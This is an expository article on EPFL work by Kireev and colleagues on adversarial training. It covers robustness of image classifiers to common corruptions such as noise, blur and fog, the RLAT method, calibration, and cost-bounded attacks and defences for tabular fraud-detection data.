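# EPFL research on adversarial training for corrupted images and categorical data

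## Background: adversarial training, corrupted images and tabular data

Adversarial training is a machine learning method for making a classifier harder to fool. At each training step, an algorithm alters the inputs, within a set limit, to make the classifier's error as large as possible, and the classifier then learns from the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method mainly for image recognition, as a defence against attackers who change pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, applied it to images with noise, blur or fog, where there is no attacker, and to tables of data such as bank records, where an attacker has to pay for each change and has little reason to hide it.

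Klim Kireev is the first author of all three papers in this work. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) found that adversarial training helps with corrupted images if the change permitted to images during training is much smaller than usual. It appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in 2022. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion worked in EPFL's Theory of Machine Learning Lab. Kireev's next paper came from the SPRING Lab, an EPFL security group, and was presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) described attackers by how much they can spend. Members of both groups then wrote *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for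 Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) for the NeurIPS conference of 2023. They trained neural networks against the same kind of attacker and transferred the networks' robustness to decision trees.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong answer of their choosing. They made a set of altered pictures that looked unchanged to people, but that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled as ostriches in every case. Many of their adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data.

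Their experiments with handwritten digits showed that the direction of a change can matter far more than its size. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of the answers were still right.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of why tiny changes to an input can fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every value by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with n, and a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Random changes of the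 same size would mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. In their best-known demonstration, reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a change of this kind switches a network's label for a picture from "panda" to "gibbon".

The EPFL thesis *Understanding generalization and robustness in modern deep learning* instead attributes adversarial vulnerability to "non-robust features", which a network learns because they work well on average but which an attacker can manipulate. Theorists are still studying the question, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

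### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, and the EPFL papers start from it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, D the distribution of the data and θ the network's weights. The loss ℓ rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker adds a change δ, chosen from Δ, to the input. The perturbation set contains every altered input x + δ that the attacker is allowed to use. The inner maximum is the attack on one input, and the outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network trains on the worst inputs the attack could find.

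For images, researchers usually define the perturbation set by a distance and a radius ε. In the ℓ∞ ball, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The usual radius on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. In the ℓ2 ball, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

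Radii in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls cannot be compared directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a total change of ℓ2 length 1.74. An ℓ2 change of length 0.1, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than half a brightness step.

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for the ℓ∞ ball repeats the update

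$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{\Delta}\Big[\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(x+\delta^{(t)},y;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

The attack starts at zero or at a random point in the ball. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture and takes a step of size α, changing each pixel value in the direction that increases the loss. If the step leaves the ball, the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. For ℓ∞, the projection clips each value of the change to the range from −ε to ε. For ℓ2, the attack steps along the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shrinks any change longer than ε. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1.

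Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255 with seven such steps per picture. Its clean accuracy, on unaltered pictures, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, measured on the same pictures under a 20-step attack, was 45.8%. That figure is an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. To test whether stronger attacks were likely, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several pictures and found that the losses it reached were close together. This is good evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

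### One-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

PGD is expensive, because every step needs another gradient computation for every training picture. The cheap alternative takes a single step from the original picture all the way to the edge of the ball. With the ℓ∞ ball this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, and with the ℓ2 ball it is the fast gradient method (FGM):

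$$\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}}=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell),\qquad \delta_{\mathrm{FGM}}=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x \ell}{\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2}$$

Training with either takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. In the original FGSM experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, but those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked digits.

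During one-step adversarial training, a network's accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to zero. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a case on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the network appear much more robust.

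FGSM finds the worst point of the ball only if the loss is close to linear inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the loss stops being close to linear during the collapse. The gradient at the image no longer resembles the gradient a short distance away, so the single step lands on a harmless point and misses dangerous ones nearby. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the two gradients point in different directions.

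In their experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to a radius of 6/255. Starting from a random point, as Wong, Rice and Kolter had proposed, extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. Other remedies have followed, but according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), they do not adequately explain the mechanism. The EPFL work on corrupted images mostly uses small radii, where one-step training is safe.

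### Common corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, formally distinguished adversarial robustness from corruption robustness. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst small change an attacker could tailor to the classifier. Corruption robustness is average accuracy over kinds of damage that occur without regard to the classifier, such as those caused by rain, a cheap lens or a file format. To measure corruption robustness, they applied 15 artificial corruptions to the test images of two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, creating CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

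| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test classifiers on corruptions they have not seen. Earlier experiments that they review support this rule, since training on one type of blur did not help with other types.

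There are several ways to turn the 75 results into one number. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on it, so that hard corruptions do not dominate. No standard AlexNet exists for CIFAR-10, so in the corruption paper Kireev and colleagues use the plain average on both datasets. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate on corruption c at severity s, it is

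$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{1}{75}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\ \sum_{c=1}^{15}\big(1-E_{s,c}\big)$$

A method can improve an average like this by doing better on the three kinds of noise, even if it does worse on fog and contrast.

### Calibration

A classifier gives a confidence along with its answer, and on damaged images one would like the confidence to fall when the answers get worse. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain the ideal with an example: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the distance from this ideal. It sorts the n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and weights the gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

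$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

For example, suppose 1,000 predictions fall into two bins. The first bin has 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 540 of them (90%) are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05. The second has 400 with an average confidence of 0.70, and 240 of them (60%) are right, so the gap is 0.10. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions, which gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%. The EPFL corruption paper uses 15 bins.

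ECE is informative only alongside accuracy, because a classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, a classifier that gave every class a probability of 10% would have an ECE of zero.

### Tables, categorical features and decision trees

Much of the data used to detect fraud comes as a table, with one row per transaction or applicant and one column, or feature, per property. Some features are numbers, such as the amount of a transaction. Others, such as card type or email domain, are categorical, which means their values come from a finite list with no natural order.

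Measures of distance between images do not carry over to tabular data. In the cost paper, Kireev and colleagues consider a fraud detector that uses the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. They ask whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is "imperceptible". That question has no sensible answer, but the change does cost the fraudster something.

Neural networks take numbers as input, so programmers commonly convert categorical features by one-hot encoding. A feature with four possible values a, b, c and d becomes four numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0, so b becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). This encoding places any two different values equally far apart, whatever they stand for, and produces long vectors when a feature has many values. Networks therefore often replace each value with an embedding, a shorter list of numbers learned during training. Values that have similar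 effects on the answer can then end up close together. Multiplying an embedding matrix Q by a value's one-hot vector gives the column of Q that is the value's embedding.

Gradients are a poor guide for an attack here. A PGD step from (0, 1, 0, 0) might lead to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0), which is not a card type. Rounding to the nearest valid value gives back the original card. A longer step leads to another card, but the gradient only describes very small changes and does not predict the effect of that switch. An attacker can instead try valid values one at a time, but this is slow. The search in the cost paper takes thousands of queries to the classifier, and adversarial training would have to run it for every row in every epoch.

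Many classifiers used on tables are not neural networks. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of tests to a row ("is the amount above $500?", "is the card a Visa?") and gives the answer stored at the end of the path. Single trees are crude, so people usually combine many into an ensemble. A random forest trains its trees separately on random portions of the data and averages their answers. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors that remain, and fast software libraries such as XGBoost and LightGBM have made it a common choice. Kireev and colleagues, in the embeddings paper, cite a 2022 comparison by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux as evidence that trees can be more accurate than neural networks on some tabular datasets.

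Gradient methods don't work on decision trees even when every feature is a number. Raising an amount from $300 to $301 normally changes no answer in the tree, so the gradient is zero, and exactly at a threshold the output jumps and the gradient is undefined. PGD therefore has no useful gradient to follow. Gradient descent can't solve the outer minimization of the min-max objective either, because training a tree means choosing questions, not adjusting weights. There are training algorithms for robust trees, but most assume an ℓ∞ limit, which treats changing an email address and changing a credit card as equally easy for an attacker.

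## Adversarial training against common image corruptions

Before 2021, most researchers who had studied the question thought that adversarial training did not improve performance on common corruptions, or even reduced it. Much of the evidence came from networks that other groups had already trained to resist attacks. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), for example, tested several published adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C and found no gain over ordinary training. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) had found a gain on CIFAR-10-C, using the networks of Mądry and colleagues. In the corruption paper, Kireev and colleagues point out that these experiments kept the radius used in the original training. A radius that works well against attacks may be a poor choice for noise and blur, so they searched for a better one.

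### Choosing the radius

The EPFL researchers adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii and tested each version on CIFAR-10-C. With ordinary training, the network classified 74.6% of the corrupted images correctly. Adversarial training at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 gave 73.8%, consistent with doubts that it helps against common corruptions, but a radius of 1/255 raised accuracy to 82.7%.

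In the search over ℓ2 radii, the average also rises and then falls as the radius increases, with the best average, 83.4%, at a radius of 0.1. A radius of 0 means ordinary training.

| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
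| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 59.3% | 50.5% | 44.0% |

Kireev and colleagues attribute the fall at large radii to a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. A network trained to withstand larger changes becomes less accurate on clean images, and eventually on corrupted ones too. At the best small radii, clean accuracy is only slightly lower, at 93.3% for ℓ∞ and 93.6% for ℓ2, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training.

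Training at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the usual choice in attack research, still beats ordinary training by almost five points. Large radii look even better on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers that Andriushchenko and Flammarion helped create. There, a much larger network trained with extra data at ℓ2 radius 0.5 reaches 88.23%, its counterpart at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 reaches 82.82%, and an ordinary network reaches 73.46%. These entries differ in network size and training data, so they don't isolate the effect of the radius, but they do show that a large radius doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of adversarial training. The safer reading of the ResNet-18 search is that the radius needs tuning.

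### Where the gains and losses fall

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C is on noise. At ℓ2 radius 0.1, average accuracy rises from 52.9% to 81.6% on the three noise corruptions and from 80.1% to 83.8% on the other twelve. Among those twelve, pixelation (76.7% to 89.9%), JPEG compression (79.3% to 90.2%) and glass blur (56.6% to 77.2%) also improve a lot.

Accuracy on fog and contrast instead falls, by 11 and 13 points. These losses begin at the smallest radius in the table, so a more careful choice of radius would reduce them but not remove them. They are much worse in networks trained at 8/255. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested three such networks on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog and got accuracies between 22.0% and 38.8%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. They cite a spatial-frequency explanation by Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in which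 adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, which noise disturbs, and more dependent on the broad variations in brightness that fog and low contrast alter.

The benefit nearly disappears on larger images. Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, because searching over radii on the full dataset would have taken too much computation. Accuracy on the corrupted images was 47.5% with ordinary training, 47.7% with ℓ∞ training and 48.4% with ℓ2 training, each at its best radius. They report repeated runs only for CIFAR-10, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.9-point gain from ℓ2 training is due to chance.

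Calibration follows a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10-C, ℓ∞ training lowered the expected calibration error from 16.6% to 10.8%, and ℓ2 training lowered it to 10.5%. On the corrupted ImageNet-100 images, ℓ∞ training raised the error from 10.0% to 12.4%, while ℓ2 training lowered it slightly, to 9.4%. The ℓ2 gain on ImageNet-100 disappears after temperature rescaling, a standard correction that makes all of a network's confidences more or less extreme by one common factor, with errors of 6.4% for ordinary training and 6.5% for ℓ2.

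### Gaussian augmentation and σ-overfitting

Adding random noise to training images is simpler than adversarial training and takes less computation, but it was less effective in experiments by Kireev and colleagues. When they added Gaussian noise to every training image, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.5%, about three points below ℓ2 adversarial training. On the 12 corruptions other than noise, accuracy was 79.4%, slightly below ordinary training. In theory, the two methods should have similar effects, because for very small changes both amount to penalising large gradients. However, penalising the gradient directly gave about 78% over all 15 corruptions, so this equivalence cannot account for the gains of either method.

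Their explanation starts from the geometry of random noise. Suppose each of an image's d values receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. The squared length of the whole change is then a sum of d terms that average σ², so its length is close to σ√d. In high dimensions it is almost never much shorter or longer. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, noise with σ = 0.05 has length

$$0.05\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 2.77$$

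give or take about 0.04. Gaussian augmentation therefore minimises the average loss near the surface of a sphere around each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|_2=\sigma\sqrt d}\;\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)$$

Adversarial training minimises the largest loss anywhere in a ball around the clean image. If that maximum is low, the loss is low throughout the ball, including for the clean image and lightly corrupted versions of it. A low average loss on the ball's surface does not guarantee a low loss inside.

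To compare a network trained on noise with an adversarially trained one, Kireev and colleagues added noise of strengths from 0 to 0.1 to 1,000 test images and recorded each network's average loss. The network trained on noise of strength 0.05 had its lowest loss just below that strength and did worse on both weaker and stronger noise, which they call σ-overfitting. The adversarially trained network's loss showed no such dip.

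A simple remedy is to add noise to only half of each training batch. Compared with adding noise to the full batch, this raised clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2% and corruption accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%. The comparison is not exact, because each scheme used the noise strength that suited it best, 0.05 for the full batch and 0.1 for the half batch. The gap in corruption accuracy was wider on ImageNet-100, where noise on every image gave 46.7% and noise on half the images gave 55.2%. The full-batch result was below that of ordinary training, even though it used the weakest noise in the search. With half-batch noise, clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.8%. The remedy is only partial, because the half-batch network's loss still had a bump at σ = 0.2, where it was about 1.6 times the loss at 0.45.

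The table breaks down the 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C into averages by group. The last row is RLAT, the method explained next.

| Training | Three noise corruptions | Other twelve | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.9% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| Noise on every image | 84.6% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Noise on half the images | 89.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| ℓ2 adversarial, radius 0.1 | 81.6% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| RLAT | 84.8% | 84.0% | 84.1% |

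Half-batch augmentation has an unfair advantage on noise because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so Kireev and colleagues mark its results as illustrative. The last three methods are practically tied on the other twelve corruptions. Adversarial training has the advantage of not needing a noise model that resembles the test corruptions, but it is not clearly more accurate than well-applied noise augmentation.

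σ-overfitting gives a good account of why noise on every image works badly. It also fits a further experiment, in which mixing clean images into adversarial training brought no benefit. The argument about the ball has a gap, though, because the one-step attack used in training finds the worst point only if the loss is nearly linear. That is plausible at a radius of 0.1.

It is unclear why training with so small a radius helps at all. The average ℓ2 distance between a clean image and its corrupted version is 2.19 for the mildest Gaussian noise and 12.17 for the heaviest snow, far more than the training radius of 0.1. Robustness to attacks does not extend nearly that far. Kireev and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Ford and colleagues, who argued that, for Gaussian noise, moving the nearest errors farther from an image also moves the typical ones farther away. The explanation remains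 tentative because blur and compression are not Gaussian noise.

### From pixel distance to LPIPS

The ℓ2 distance is a poor measure of how badly a corruption damages an image. At the highest severity, brightness changes move CIFAR-10 images further than fog does (12.95 against 10.20), though fog causes many more errors. For elastic distortion, the distance falls from 7.37 to 4.76 as the severity rises.

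LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares images by a neural network's internal activations. With φ_l(x) for the activations at layer l and α_l for the weight of that layer, the distance between images x and z in a network of L layers is

$$d(x,z)=\sqrt{\alpha_1\|\phi_1(x)-\phi_1(z)\|_2^2+\dots+\alpha_L\|\phi_L(x)-\phi_L(z)\|_2^2}$$

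To build LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and fitted the weights to people's judgements of which images look more alike. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS tracks the error rate across severities better than ℓ2 does for every group of corruptions except noise. However, because LPIPS is computed by a neural network, it is itself open to attack. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reduces this problem by training the distance adversarially.

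An attack limited by LPIPS takes a lot of computation. PGD has to move the image back into the permitted set after each step, and no formula gives the nearest permitted image under LPIPS. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) therefore developed approximate attacks. The one that needs the least computation replaces the strict limit with a penalty for exceeding it. They used it in a training method called Fast PAT (fast perceptual adversarial training), which still takes ten attack steps per image.

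### Relaxed LPIPS adversarial training

Kireev and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking the activations directly. Suppose first that LPIPS uses a single layer. Split the network into the part φ up to that layer and the part h after it, so that its output is h(φ(x)). The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(h(\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

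Now give the change in the activations a name of its own, a slack variable:

$$\tilde\delta=\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)$$

(The main text of the paper prints this difference the other way round, which must be a slip, since the next line would not follow.) With it the problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta,\tilde\delta}\ \ell\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon,\quad\tilde\delta=\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)$$

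So far nothing has changed except the notation. The last condition requires that some altered image x + δ really produce the altered activations. RLAT drops it:

$$\max_{\tilde\delta}\ \ell\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

The relaxed problem is an ordinary ℓ2 problem one layer deeper in the network, and a one-step attack can handle it. The relaxation still allows every change available to the original attacker, so its maximum is at least as high as the true one. However, the network may train on activations that no image could produce.

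With several layers, each gets its own perturbation and its own limit. For a network that applies the layers g₁, …, g_L in turn, the relaxed problem is

$$\max_{\tilde\delta^{(1)},\dots,\tilde\delta^{(L)}}\ \ell\big(g_L(\dots g_1(x+\tilde\delta^{(1)})\dots+\tilde\delta^{(L)}),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\tilde\delta^{(l)}\|_2\le\varepsilon_l$$

The perturbations are zero at layers that the method leaves alone. One training step on a batch goes as follows:

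1. Set all perturbations to zero, run the images through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation at each chosen layer.
2. At each chosen layer, set the perturbation to the gradient divided by its length and multiplied by ε_l.
3. Run the images again with all the perturbations added at once, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, and update the weights on the resulting loss.

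Kireev and colleagues perturb the input, the output of the first convolution and the outputs of the four main groups of layers after it. They tried other combinations, which did worse. A strict derivation would set each limit to ε/√α_l, but Zhang and colleagues fitted their weights α_l to a fixed network, whereas RLAT perturbs the network that it is training. The limits therefore come from a rule of thumb,

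$$\varepsilon_l=\frac{1}{l}\,\frac{d_l}{d_{\mathrm{in}}}\,\varepsilon$$

where d_l is the number of activations at layer l and d_in the number of input values. The only argument for this rule is that it worked better than the other simple rules they tried.

RLAT uses a different network and different weights from LPIPS, so its connection to LPIPS as a model of human perception is loose, though an experiment gives it some support. When Kireev and colleagues attacked the trained networks with one of Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual attacks, the RLAT networks were more robust than those trained with ℓ2 adversarial training or Fast PAT, with each method tuned for corruptions. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that training on perturbed layers was not new, but they were the first to derive it from LPIPS and to use it against common corruptions.

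### What RLAT adds

On CIFAR-10-C, RLAT reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for ℓ2 training. Three RLAT runs averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the difference is probably real, but it is small and comes mostly from the noise corruptions. RLAT was also slightly more accurate than ℓ2 training with a larger network (85.9% vs. 85.5%) and on corrupted ImageNet-100 images (48.8% vs. 48.4%).

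RLAT's main advantage over Fast PAT is speed. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours with RLAT and 9.4 hours with Fast PAT, compared with 0.8 hours for ordinary training and 1.3 hours for ℓ2 adversarial training. RLAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is also higher than both figures Kireev and colleagues give for Fast PAT, 80.6% in the main results and 82.4% in the breakdown by severity.

RLAT is more useful when combined with data augmentation. AugMix, by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), applies several random chains of operations such as rotation and shearing to an image and blends the results. An optional consistency loss penalises the network for predicting differently on the original and the blended versions.

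| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 86.6% | 52.3% |
| AugMix + RLAT | 88.5% | 54.8% |
| AugMix + consistency loss | 88.6% | 59.3% |
| AugMix + consistency loss + RLAT | 89.6% | 61.1% |

Part of this gain would have come from any adversarial training. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix with the consistency loss and plain ℓ2 adversarial training reached 89.0%, so perturbing inner layers accounts for 0.6 points of the one-point improvement. On ImageNet-100, the 1.8-point gain came with a 1.3-point drop in clean accuracy, from 88.4% to 87.1%. RLAT also improved DeepAugment, which distorts images with an image-to-image network, from 85.3% to 87.8% on CIFAR-10-C.

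The improvements barely carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar images. In Kireev and colleagues' tests of the ImageNet-100 networks, RLAT raised accuracy from 5.9% to 6.3% on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Accuracy fell from 33.2% to 33.1% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

The way the researchers chose the radii is also a weakness. For each method, they used the radius with the best accuracy on the 15 test corruptions, as earlier papers had done, although the benchmark is meant for unseen corruptions. They checked this by repeating the selection on four spare corruptions that come with the benchmark, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. The same radius was best in every case except ℓ∞ training on ImageNet-100, where the test accuracy didn't change, so the selection probably didn't inflate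 the results much. But the spare corruptions are similar to the test ones, so the check cannot show that the same radii would suit other kinds of corruption.

### Later evidence

The ResNet-18 trained with RLAT, AugMix and the consistency loss ranks sixth of 23 on RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C leaderboard, with 89.60% accuracy. RLAT alone ranks seventeenth. The two leading entries are NoisyMix, which combines augmentation with injected noise, and an ensemble of pruned networks, both with 92.78%. The leaderboard has no entries from after 2022.

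On the full ImageNet-C, the results that Croce and colleagues list still resemble those that made researchers sceptical. A network trained for ℓ∞ robustness classifies 36.09% of images correctly, less than the 39.48% of a smaller, ordinary ResNet-50. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, reaches 67.55%.

More recent comparisons show modest gains from adversarial training. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50. Ordinary training reached 39.2% accuracy, and discrete adversarial training, which attacks a compressed code for the image instead of its pixels, reached 41.1%. The paper's own method, which returns the network's first layers to an earlier state partway through training, reached 43.1%, or 46.5% with a stronger training recipe. A method that uses no attack and multiplies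 the network's weights by random noise during training reached 41.4%. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2024) had proposed this method and reported an error of 58.6% on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, against 58.9% for a worst-case version that takes twice as long to train.

For the highest accuracy, the choice of model now matters more than any of the above. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on six kinds of altered images, including those in ImageNet-C. They measured the share of correct answers that became wrong when the images were altered. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4-point drop in this share, and a tenfold increase in training data with a 3.2-point drop. Some of the most robust models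 were trained on carefully selected, unlabeled images.

Later work has been slow to adopt the finding about the radius. Amerehi and Healy (2024), in *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness*, cite the corruption paper as one side of an unsettled dispute, then train their own adversarial baselines at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 76 times the best radius in the ResNet-18 search. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robustness to random changes, uses a radius of 8/255 for every dataset except MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it uses 0.3.

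Researchers disagree about whether findings on attacks should apply to corruptions. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) doubt that they should, because attacks add fine-grained noise while corruptions such as fog change the structure of the whole image. The results on fog and contrast support this view, but training on tiny worst-case changes improved accuracy on JPEG compression, pixelation and glass blur by more than ten points each, which counts against a complete separation. Training on the corruptions themselves can transfer even less. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), models fine-tuned on blurred images improved on blur but not on noise, and those fine-tuned on noise did not improve on blur.

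## Attacks limited by money and adversarial training on categorical data

Imperceptibility is hard to define for tabular data, and in the cost paper Kireev and colleagues argue that it may not matter to a fraudster anyway. They ask why a defender should worry only about an attacker who changes a $200 transaction to $201, when one who gets $2,000 past the detector does far more harm. They argue that the cost of an attack is a better guide than imperceptibility to whether anyone will attempt it.

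Before work on adversarial images began, Lowd and Meek (2005) described attackers who look for the cheapest way past a classifier. Most researchers dropped this approach when they turned to images, where the distance between the original and altered pictures was a more natural limit on attacks.

### Attackers with a budget

A cost-bounded adversary has a budget of ε dollars and may make any changes whose total price stays within it. For a row x with m features, the total is the sum of the prices of the individual changes:

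$$c(x,x')=\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i(x_i,x'_i)\le\varepsilon$$

In the cost matrix for a categorical feature, the entry in row j and column k is the price of changing value j to value k. Keeping the same value costs nothing, and an infinite price marks a change as impossible. The price can depend on the direction of the change. For example, a fraudster can easily raise the number of email addresses a bank has seen on a device, but can't delete the bank's records to lower it.

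The cost paper also describes a utility-bounded adversary, who attacks only if the gain g(x) exceeds the cost by at least a margin τ:

$$g(x)-c(x,x')\ge\tau$$

If the gain from a row is fixed, this gives each row its own budget of g(x) − τ, so an attacker can spend more on a bigger theft. Training against one fixed budget can fail against such attackers. On HomeCredit, a dataset of 300,000 home-loan applications, it did little to stop them, and one network trained for a $4,000 budget made their attacks more profitable. Training with a separate budget for each row gave some protection against both kinds of attacker. The later work on embeddings nevertheless uses a fixed budget.

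### The graph-search attack

To find attacks, Kireev and colleagues treat every possible row as a point in a graph and connect two rows if they differ in one feature. From the current row v, the attack tries each affordable single change, leading to a row t, and computes

$$\frac{f(t)-f(v)}{c(v,t)}$$

where f is the classifier's score for the answer the attacker wants. This is the gain in score per dollar. The attack makes the change with the highest value and repeats the process from the new row, until the classifier gives the wanted answer or the search runs out of affordable changes. It needs the classifier's scores but no gradients, so it also works on decision trees.

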